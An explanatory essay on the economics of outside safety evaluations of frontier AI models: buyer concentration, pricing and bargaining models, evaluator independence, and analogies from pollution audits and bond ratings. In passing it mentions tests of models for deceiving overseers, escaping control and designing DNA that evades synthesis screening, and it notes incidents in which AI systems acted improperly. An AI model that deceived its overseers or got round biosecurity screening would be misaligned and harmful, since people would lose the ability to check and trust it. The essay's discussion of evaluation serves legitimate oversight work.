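# Frontier AI developers and governments as the main buyers of outside safety evaluations

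## Who buys outside safety tests, who sells them, and how they are paid for

An outside evaluation of an AI model is a test of the model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people who do not work for the developer. Such tests matter most for the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies train. These companies, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisations that do the testing, called evaluators, may be nonprofits or businesses. They may test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a pathogen, or for bad conduct, such as lying or going beyond its assigned task. They may also examine a company's safety procedures.

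Frontier AI developers and a few government bodies are the main customers for outside safety tests. Economists call it buyer concentration when a few customers make most of the purchases in a market, and many industries have it. This market is unusual because the customer is often the company being tested, and it also owns the unreleased model that the evaluator needs to access. Evaluators with so few customers may have to accept the price they are offered. The customers' choices may also determine which risks are tested and which are neglected because nobody pays for the work. Evaluators may be less independent when they hope for another contract from the company they are judging. A small organisation can also lose much of its work when one customer changes its plans.

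### A biology test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. Before the release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested how far the model could help with dangerous biology. The two organisations had agreed on five business days for the test. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an explainer from the American public broadcaster NPR, reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

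An evaluator also needs access. Depending on what the developer allows, this can include unreleased models, versions without safeguards, records of a model's reasoning, internal documents and staff. SecureBio's policy is to ask for a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training, because a determined user might get around both. OpenAI supplied both kinds. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a pre-release version, a "helpful-only" version that answers any request however harmful, and two configurations with safeguards. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, risks and tests.) According to the card, the programs that normally block hazardous requests were off during the capability tests.

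Part of the test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, an exam with 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. The virologists who took it averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 57.8% on the questions it did not refuse to answer.

Other parts take many steps. In one, the model had to rebuild biological AI tools from the papers describing them. On the same six tasks, the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another part, the model had to design DNA sequences that evade the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. Astra scored 0.728, narrowly beating the previous record of 0.726. One of its answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn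 full marks, but SecureBio's experts doubted the method would be efficient or reliable in practice.

Experts also question the model by hand. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, from 2 to 9 April 2026, and three biologists with PhDs spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with it.

The public gets a summary in the system card, and Astra's gives SecureBio's work four paragraphs. OpenAI had also run the virology exam in-house and got 55.78%, counting refusals as failures, so SecureBio's result on that exam mostly confirmed what the company already knew. The card lists no in-house counterpart to the tool-building or DNA-screening tasks, so SecureBio's results on those added new information. But OpenAI concluded from four tests of its own that Astra stays below "Critical", the top level of biological risk in its safety policy. Developers don't need a pass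 from SecureBio to release a model, and its findings served as further evidence alongside OpenAI's own tests, which is also how OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose of outside tests.

SecureBio also publishes under its own name. It shows the developer a draft, and the developer may point out confidential business information for removal, but SecureBio's rules don't let the developer remove bad results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes an unfavorable result for OpenAI's model, which refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%.

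Outside tests don't always produce more alarming results than a developer's own. OpenAI used Irregular, a commercial evaluator, to test Astra's cyber abilities. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, who let the model run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, reported working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI put Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber risk. The two set-ups probably differed too much for a direct comparison, but a developer's staff may have more time and computing power to spend on a model than any outsider gets.

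### Other kinds of outside work

Developers buy several kinds of work under the name of outside safety testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company did the expensive retraining itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method over several weeks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much help they got.

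In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system or its safeguards fail. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of GPT-4o before its launch, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recognises that outside evaluators can also provide specialist knowledge or extra staff when testing is busy. In that role they are close to ordinary contractors, and their work has little to do with checking anyone's claims. Counting this work as "outside evaluation" therefore overstates how much independent checking takes place.

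### Why the buyers are few

Anyone with an account can test a model that is already on sale, and most outside assessors work from public information and public products, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Testing an unreleased model requires access from its owner, and few companies own one risky enough to cause concern. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator at the centre of the field, names only five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

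Brundage and colleagues write that when developers grant deeper access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know these contracts well because their organisations are the sellers, but who also have an interest in better ones. The developers' own body describes much the same arrangement on timing, though more favourably, saying that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

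Evaluators are also scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks few of them can do rigorous and secure work. Scarcity seems to give them little leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, says that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. These are the views of critics and sellers, but evaluators do need a developer's permission to test its model before release. By NPR's account, no law obliges a developer to hire an outside evaluator, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it.

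Demand for outside safety evaluations rose in autumn 2026 because of a series of incidents that summer in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect. After the incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would expand their work with outside evaluators. At the end of September, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge at the White House that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

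### Four roles that one body can combine

In an outside evaluation of an unreleased model, the developer can fill every role except the evaluator's. It pays, its product is the subject, it supplies the access, and it uses the result when deciding whether to release the model and with what safeguards. An arrangement in which the party under examination chooses and pays its examiner is called subject-pays. By contrast, when a supermarket sends a supplier's cheese to a laboratory, the supermarket pays and uses the result, the supplier is the subject, and the laboratory could get more of the cheese from any shop.

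The developer whose model is tested does not always pay for the test. A donor may pay instead while the developer provides access to the model, so the evaluator depends on the developer for access but not for payment. Customers, insurers, investors and governments also have reasons to read the results, though they seldom commission the tests.

Governments test AI models themselves, fund outside evaluators, and hire them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are state safety institutes that test advanced AI, and OpenAI names both among the bodies it works with. The European Commission hires evaluators to help it apply the AI Act. One state body can have several roles. UK AISI also funds METR, which lists it among its supporters, and the two work as partners and test models from some of the same companies.

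### The sellers

METR measures what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) can do and whether they might escape their developers' control. Transluce is a nonprofit research group. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, focuses on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. SecureBio covers biology.

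Among the companies, Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Irregular measures models' offensive hacking ability. Vals AI runs benchmarks based on professional work in fields such as law and finance, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

Large consultancies are new to this market. Accenture, which works with the British AI company Faculty, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators with employee-like access inside Anthropic, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. Another part of Accenture already helps Anthropic sell AI tools to large firms. Accenture is almost certainly too large to depend on safety-work fees for its survival, as a small nonprofit might, but the sales partnership gives it a different reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

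### Four ways of paying

The simplest form of payment is a fee. OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and that some decline. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and its public reports disclose which arrangement applied. Both organisations rule out any payment that depends on the result. An evaluator therefore earns no more from an assessment by reporting a favourable result, but it may still worry that a harsh report will lose it future work.

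Payment in kind is free or subsidised use of a developer's models, either instead of money or alongside it. It can be valuable because long tests of a capable model use a lot of computing power. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (the units in which developers meter and bill model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering. In a report quoted by NPR, METR conceded that this free use, along with its work with nonpublic models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

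Donations fund most of METR's work. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, and it turns down gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This keeps the developers' money out but makes METR depend on donors, who have their own priorities.

The fourth way to pay for outside tests is a public contract. METR earns a small part of its income from technical assistance to the European AI Office, the Commission's body for advanced AI, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. SecureBio belongs to a consortium under FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, that won one lot of a Commission tender for technical assistance on AI safety. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt its existing biology tests for the Commission, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how well human experts do on them.

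## What economic theory predicts when buyers are few

Economists have studied markets with few buyers since the 1930s, mostly to explain wages. They have also studied whether accountants can stay honest about the companies that pay them. Models from both areas need some adjustment for AI safety tests, but they give fairly definite predictions about prices, which tests are chosen, and whether evaluators remain independent and stay in business.

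### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. If four customers account for 40, 30, 20 and 10% of spending on outside safety tests, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index ranges from near zero, when there are many small buyers, to 10,000, when there is only one. A market above 1,800 is considered highly concentrated, according to the US Department of Justice's explanatory page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

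Competition authorities mostly worry about concentrated sellers. But the Department of Justice's *Guideline 10*, part of the rules US authorities use to judge mergers, applies the same tools to buyers. It warns that when buyers compete less, they may pay less or buy less, which gives suppliers less reason to invest in capacity or innovation.

Financial auditing, the obvious comparison for AI evaluation, has few sellers and many buyers. Gerakos and Syverson (2013), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, describe a market with mandated demand and concentrated supply, and they examine what would happen if one of the "Big 4" accounting firms left it. An evaluator of frontier models that loses a client has only a handful of others to turn to, while an auditor can look among thousands of companies.

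The index can also understate a developer's bargaining power. Only OpenAI can let an outsider test an unreleased OpenAI model, so an evaluator that wants to test that model has to deal with OpenAI, however many other developers there are.

### One buyer and many sellers

In 1933, Joan Robinson set out the theory of monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Suppose one developer buys all outside safety tests. Each test is worth v to the developer, which pays every evaluator the same price per test, w. To get more tests, the developer has to offer a higher price, because evaluators must attract staff from other work. The elasticity of supply, e, measures how strongly the number of tests supplied responds to the price. If e = 2, a 1% higher price brings 2% more tests.

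An extra test costs the developer more than its price, because the higher price applies to all the other tests too. The full cost of one more test works out at w × (1 + 1/e), and the developer keeps buying until this equals v. Solving for the price gives:

w = v × e/(1 + e)

At e = 2, the evaluator gets two thirds of what the test is worth. Say a test is worth $300,000 to the developer, which buys 100 tests a year at $200,000 each. To get one more, it must raise the price by about 0.5%, to $201,000. It then pays $201,000 for the new test and an extra $1,000 for each of the other 100. The total, $301,000, is slightly more than the test is worth, so the developer stops at 100.

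If many developers competed for the same evaluators, the price would rise to the full $300,000 and evaluators would supply 225 tests, assuming the elasticity stayed at 2. The 125 missing tests may matter more for safety than the lower fees.

The result depends heavily on e. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024), a survey of research on wages, reports that estimates for whole labour markets typically lie between 0.5 and 5. With e in that range, the formula gives the seller between one third and five sixths of the value. e is higher when sellers have other work available. A cybersecurity company can go back to testing banks' software if developers pay badly, whereas a group that specialises in whether AI models deceive people has fewer alternatives. The two-thirds figure is realistic for at least some markets. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, which uses administrative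 data on factories, estimates that manufacturing workers earn about 65 cents of the marginal dollar they generate.

The effect is smaller with several large buyers. Azar and Marinescu measure it by the markdown, the gap between value and price as a percentage of the price, which is 50% for the single buyer in the example. If several buyers each decide how much to buy, taking the others' purchases into account, a buyer's markdown equals its market share divided by e. At e = 2, a developer with 40% of the market would have a markdown of 20%. The average markdown is the concentration index divided by e, with the shares written as fractions. Buyers with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the market have an index of 0.30, so their average markdown at e = 2 is 15%.

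Even that could be too high, because if developers outbid each other for identical evaluators, two developers are enough to push the price up to the full value, since whichever one pays less gets nobody. Azar and Marinescu note that economists generally consider this unrealistic for labour markets. Workers care about more than pay, so they don't all leave when a rival offers slightly more. Evaluators are probably similar. They want early access to important models and freedom to publish, so a developer that offers both can pay less. At the extreme, METR works with developers but takes no money from them.

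Rising fees wouldn't prove that buyers had lost power. Wages can rise in a concentrated labor market when the dominant employer becomes more productive. Similarly, fees for safety tests could rise after a series of AI incidents because the tests have become more valuable to developers, while evaluators still get the same share of that value.

### Bargaining when sellers are few too

The monopsony model, in which many small sellers can only take or leave the price, doesn't describe AI evaluation very well because evaluators are scarce too. A developer that wants a virology test needs an evaluator with virologists, which narrows the field further. When there are few buyers and few sellers, they negotiate, and the price depends on what each could do without the other.

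Let c be the evaluator's cost and v the value of the test to the developer. Let v0 be the net value that the developer would get from testing in-house instead, after its own costs. The gain from making a deal is then v − v0 − c. If b is the share of this gain that the evaluator can secure, then:

price = c + b(v − v0 − c)

Suppose the test is worth $500,000 to the developer and costs the evaluator $100,000, and the evaluator's bargaining share is 0.3. If the developer can't do the test itself, v0 is zero and the price is $220,000. If testing in-house has a net value of $300,000, the surplus to be shared falls from $400,000 to $100,000, and the price falls to $130,000.

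By this formula, an outsider should be able to charge most for work that the developer can't do. SecureBio would be in a weak bargaining position if it charged only for its virology exam, which OpenAI also ran in-house, and in a stronger one if it charged for its tool-building and DNA-screening tasks, for which OpenAI reported no equivalent of its own.

The number of buyers affects the price through the evaluator's alternatives. Suppose in-house testing is worth $300,000, and another developer would pay $180,000 for the same weeks of work. The evaluator won't accept less than $180,000, so replacing c with $180,000 in the formula raises the price from $130,000 to $186,000. An evaluator with no other buyer would receive $56,000 less.

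Access to an unreleased model can instead lower the price, because it may help the evaluator's research or reputation. If the evaluator values access at $50,000, it can treat the test as costing $50,000 less, and the price drops from $130,000 to $95,000. The evaluator would still accept, even though the work costs $100,000. An organisation can therefore willingly agree to tests that lose money, though it then needs other funding.

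### Which tests find a buyer

In both models, v includes only the test's value to the developer, not its value to everyone else. Suppose a new test costs $100,000 and would spare the public $1 million in expected harm, but is worth only $80,000 to the developer. No price suits both the evaluator and the developer, so nobody runs the test unless a government or a donor pays.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that the market rewards dramatic tests of what a model is able to do. Their findings get media attention and can make the developer look good, since even an alarming ability shows that the model is capable. Developers can promote such findings by choosing who gets access and what to feature in a system card. Tests of how a model tends to behave are rewarded less, because misbehaviour makes almost as good a headline when it occurs 1% of the time as when it occurs 50% of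 the time. Leicht also thinks that commercial demand can sustain narrower assurance services, while evaluations aimed at safety need political support, such as grants and state contracts.

This argument rests on incentives rather than data, and developers also have incentives to avoid dramatic results. A model that scores too high on a dangerous skill may need expensive safeguards before release, and worried customers may stay away. So theory doesn't settle whether developers will buy too many or too few tests likely to give alarming results. It does suggest that when a handful of companies buy most evaluations, a risk that none of them wants to examine will go largely untested.

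### Hold-up

An evaluator often has to invest before it can sell anything. It may write software to run inside a developer's secure systems, or train staff in that developer's procedures. If only one customer can use the result, that customer can wait until the evaluator has spent the money and then insist on a lower price, a problem economists call hold-up.

In the earlier example, the test costs $100,000 and the developer's in-house alternative is worth $300,000. Suppose $60,000 of the cost is for building tools and $40,000 is for running the test. If the two sides sign a contract first, the price is $130,000 and the evaluator earns $30,000. If the evaluator builds the tools first, it can't recover the $60,000 by walking away, so only the remaining $40,000 counts in the negotiation. The formula then gives a price of $88,000, and the evaluator loses $12,000. An evaluator that expects this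 won't build the tools, even though the test would give the two sides $100,000 to share.

A second developer that could use the same tools on the same terms would solve the problem. The evaluator would get $48,000 above running costs from each developer, or $96,000 in total, which is more than the tools cost. Having few buyers therefore pushes evaluators towards tests that work on any model, such as a written exam, and away from tools that fit only one company's systems. Embedded assessment seems especially exposed to this problem, since much of what an evaluator learns inside one developer is useless at another. Payment in advance, a contract for several years or a donor who pays for the tools would each protect the evaluator.

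The developer can get stuck as well. Once an evaluator knows its systems, replacing that evaluator means paying someone else to learn them.

### DeAngelo's argument about dependence

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo examined this mutual dependence between auditors and their clients in two 1981 papers. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, retrace her reasoning. A first audit is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Auditors who compete for a new client therefore bid below cost and expect to recover the loss in later years, when the work is cheaper. An auditor might charge $90,000 a year when the first audit costs $120,000 and each later one costs $80,000. It would then need three later audits to break even. If the client dismisses it sooner, the auditor loses money, which gives the client power over it.

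DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argues that an auditor's other clients keep it honest. If it covers up a problem for one client and someone finds out, it may lose the profits it expects from the rest. A larger firm has more of these profits to lose, so DeAngelo treats a firm's size as a guide to audit quality, which she defines as the chance that the auditor will both discover a problem and report it.

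A simple version shows why the number of clients matters so much. Suppose an evaluator has N clients, all equally profitable, and finds something damaging about one of them. If it reports the finding, it loses that client and keeps N − 1. If it suppresses the finding, there is a chance p that someone exposes it, and then it loses every client. On average it keeps (1 − p) × N. Suppression pays when (1 − p) × N is greater than N − 1, which simplifies to:

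p < 1/N

An evaluator with 4 clients of equal size gains from suppressing a finding if the chance of exposure is below 25%. With 40 clients, the chance must be below 2.5%. With a single client, the evaluator gains unless exposure is certain. When clients differ in size, the threshold is the client's share of the evaluator's profits, so if a developer brings in 40% of profits, the evaluator gains from suppressing a finding about it when the chance of exposure is below 40%.

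Large accounting firms are at the safe end of this range. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) measured how much auditors depended on particular clients, using the clients' sales as a proxy for fees. At each of the Big Five firms of the time, the biggest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the firm's total audited client sales. In the local offices that wrote the audit reports, a client averaged around 8%, though the study found no sign that offices were more lenient with their larger clients. Australian guidance from the period suggested that an office get no more than 15% of its fees from one client. An AI evaluator with four equal customers would get 25% of its fees from each.

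### Would exposure really cost an evaluator its clients?

Simunic and Stein call it an extreme assumption that an auditor caught cheating loses all its other clients. The auditor might instead keep working, with a worse reputation, for clients who want less scrutiny. A developer may even prefer an evaluator known to be lenient. If an evaluator that is caught loses only half its clients, the threshold doubles, to 50% for an evaluator with four clients and 5% for one with 40.

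The assumption that an evaluator always loses the client by reporting honestly is extreme too. If developers drop a critical evaluator only one time in five, an evaluator with four clients gains from suppressing a critical finding only when the chance of exposure is below 5%. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer high-risk biology prompts than the best models do, and OpenAI still had SecureBio test its next flagship model. This case shows that criticism doesn't always end the relationship, though one case can't establish how often developers keep a critical evaluator.

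The chance that an evaluator is caught leaving something out probably varies a lot between tests. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can repeat an ordinary test and may find what an evaluator left out. Few outsiders can repeat a test on a version without safeguards, or check what an evaluator saw inside a developer's offices. So it may be harder to discover that an evaluator held something back when the evaluator had deeper access.

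An evaluator can also test less thoroughly or choose gentler words instead of hiding a finding outright. Simunic and Stein argue that penalties for fraud, such as jail or the loss of a licence, deter auditors, whatever their size, from lying deliberately, and that trouble is more likely where it is unclear what counts as an error. AI evaluation has few settled criteria for how much dangerous ability is too much, so evaluators have plenty of room to interpret an awkward result mildly.

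An evaluator that refuses fees and lives on donations still has some reason to keep developers happy, because it can lose access. The same calculation applies, with N as the number of developers that give it access. With four developers, the threshold is again 25%. Suppression is less tempting if donors would leave after a cover-up. If their money is worth as much to the evaluator as access to six developers, exposure puts ten units at stake instead of four, and the threshold falls to 10%.

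More evaluators would not necessarily help either. If the number of developers stays the same, a dissatisfied developer simply has more evaluators to switch to. Geng, Zhang and Zhou (2019) found something similar in accounting, where stronger competition among auditors made their clients' bank loans more expensive, especially when the client was important to its auditor.

### The risk of living on four customers

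Having few customers also makes an evaluator's income unsteady. If each customer independently has a 20% chance of buying nothing next year, an evaluator with four customers that pay the same amount has an 18% chance of losing at least half its income. With 40 such customers, the chance is below one in ten thousand.

The real risk is likely to be greater, because a fall in investment or a change in the law could affect all developers' decisions at once. An evaluator must still pay salaries in a bad year, and one that accepted fees near or below its costs in return for access won't have saved much.

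### Reasons to expect better

The buyers' expertise is one feature of this market that benefits both evaluators and the public. Most people can't judge what an AI model can do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality the customer can't directly assess. But a developer's researchers can check an evaluator's methods, and they need tests for each new model, so a careless evaluator should soon lose their business. That protects the technical quality of the work, but it doesn't help if the developer has asked too narrow a question.

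Developers also gain from an evaluator that other people believe. Simunic and Stein give the example of an owner selling half of a company. The company is worth $100,000 if its accounts are right and $80,000 if they overstate its earnings, and the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that they do. Half the average value is $47,000. But an honest owner would refuse that price, since half the company is worth $50,000, and only owners with false accounts would accept. The buyer therefore offers $40,000. A credible audit that costs the company $3,000 and cuts the chance of error to 10% raises the offer to $47,500. The fee also takes $1,500 off the value of the half that the owner keeps, so an honest owner ends up $6,000 better off. The owner wants a strict auditor because buyers would not pay more after a lenient audit.

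The same could be true of an AI developer if business customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with it, or paid less, without a credible outside test. I think this is the most hopeful argument in the theory, but many people a dangerous model could harm never buy anything from its developer, so they have no payment to withhold.

Scarce evaluators can also refuse work, and Apollo Research declined to give an assessment in one case in 2026. In the bargaining formula, scarcity would raise b, but a higher b helps the evaluator less when the developer has a good in-house alternative. If in-house testing is worth $300,000, even an evaluator with all the bargaining power could charge no more than $200,000 for the test worth $500,000. Refusal is much more effective when the developer wants credibility, because the developer can't produce an independent opinion in-house.

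All these formulas leave out a great deal. Dave and colleagues argue that formal models become unmanageable once many actors with different information respond to one another, so they built a simulation instead, with developers, customers, funders, a regulator and the media. When the simulated evaluator kept its test questions private, scores came closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved further from it on a few. The simulation isn't evidence about real companies, but its mixed result is a reason not to rely too heavily on two-party formulas.

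### Predictions for the four questions

| Question | Prediction when buyers are few | What could weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Evaluators get less than their tests are worth to developers, and sometimes less than cost if they value access | Developers outbid each other, or lack the skills to test in-house |
| Choice of tests | Developers buy fewer tests and choose those useful to them; evaluators avoid tools that only one customer can use | Governments or donors pay for neglected tests; contracts cover the cost of tools in advance |
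| Independence | Evaluators have more reason to soften or suppress findings, even if they take no fees | Exposure is likely, readers penalise weak testing, or evaluators can afford to refuse work |
| Survival | Losing one or two customers can threaten a small evaluator | Long contracts, savings, donations or customers in other industries |

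## Experiments on who pays the auditor, from other industries

Economic theory predicts that examiners will go easier on whoever chooses and pays them, but not by how much. Researchers have measured the effect in other industries with a field experiment on pollution audits in India, laboratory markets for auditors, and a historical change in who paid for American bond ratings. Studies of companies with only a few customers also suggest how a small evaluator might fare, but they are statistical comparisons, so they can't establish cause as firmly.

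### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000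 rupees, then about $200. The average price was around 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo and her co-authors worked with the regulator to test a different system, using all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions. They chose 233 plants at random for the reform and left the other 240 under the old rules. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit covered the average cost and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

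In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average payment stayed at 45,000.

### False reports fell by about 80%

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules and found the usual reports misleading. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. They found 59% of plants over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

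Across all pollutants, 56% of the re-checked readings at these plants were within the limits, and auditors falsely reported a further 29% as compliant. The reform cut this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors in the reformed group still reported some readings falsely, placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reformed system than at the others, so the improvement can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the scheme.

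About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

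The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harsher penalties for the worst violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, compared with over 70% where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where plants had reason to fear penalties.

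The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

### Why it's hard to say which part worked

Every reformed plant got all the changes together, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. If auditors got a higher fee but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the re-checks. And an auditor assigned at random but paid less than the cost of the measurements would still have a reason to skip them.

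Two comparisons hint at the separate effects, and both suggest that auditors responded to the prospect of someone measuring their accuracy. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported suddenly rose by 0.26 standard deviations at reformed plants relative to the others. Among plants still under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently been re-checked. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else may have contributed.

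The Gujarat experiment can't show what a central pool would achieve by itself, because the pool came with random assignment, re-checks and a fee that covered the work. That limit applies when people cite it in support of pooled funds for AI evaluation.

Gujarat's auditors also had many customers. In the first year, 42 audit firms served the 340 plants in the sample that filed reports, or about eight plants each. Under DeAngelo's argument, the fear of losing other clients should have helped keep the auditors honest, but that fear does little if the other clients want lenient audits too. If more developers bought AI evaluations, each evaluator would depend less on any one of them, but the Gujarat results suggest that this wouldn't be enough to keep evaluators honest if the developers all preferred lenient reports.

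### Letting investors choose the auditor

Laboratory experiments can change who chooses the auditor while keeping other conditions the same. Participants play roles such as manager and auditor in a small artificial market, and the experimenter knows the facts that the auditor is supposed to report. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor and directly measured how often auditors compromised their independence. Auditors did so less often when investors, rather than managers, had this power.

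A later laboratory study, *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, tested an arrangement closer to the one in Gujarat. An independent third party hired auditors at random and told them explicitly that they worked on behalf of the investors. Audit quality rose significantly, even though auditors could not win more work by auditing well, because hiring was random. It rose further when the third party took auditors' past accuracy into account.

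These results suggest that the choice of auditor matters even without Gujarat's other reforms. But an artificial market leaves out most of what ties real auditors to their clients, such as years of working together or the hope of selling them other services. The experimenter also knows the right answer, which makes accuracy easy to reward.

Outside the laboratory, changing the rules may not change who actually chooses the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the hiring of auditors at American public companies from managers to audit committees made up of board members. According to *Auditor Hiring Control*, managers seem to have stayed involved. If an independent body chose AI evaluators but relied on the developer's advice on whom to pick, the developer could keep much of its influence.

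Making companies change auditors every few years is another possible remedy, but it may not help. *Academic Report Questions Benefits of Auditor Term Limits* (Accounting & Compliance Alert, 2015) describes an experiment in which auditors who had to rotate were less willing to challenge a client's questionable accounting than those who could stay. Gujarat's three-year limit hadn't prevented widespread false reporting. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor has to invest heavily in learning about the client. This probably applies to evaluators working inside a frontier developer, who have to learn its systems before they can find much.

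### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, produce at least 95% of corporate bond ratings, according to Penn State. They charge the companies that issue the bonds, but before the 1970s investors paid for the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

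In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A recession or a change in the bond market should have affected both agencies, but only S&P changed its source of income in 1974.

While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

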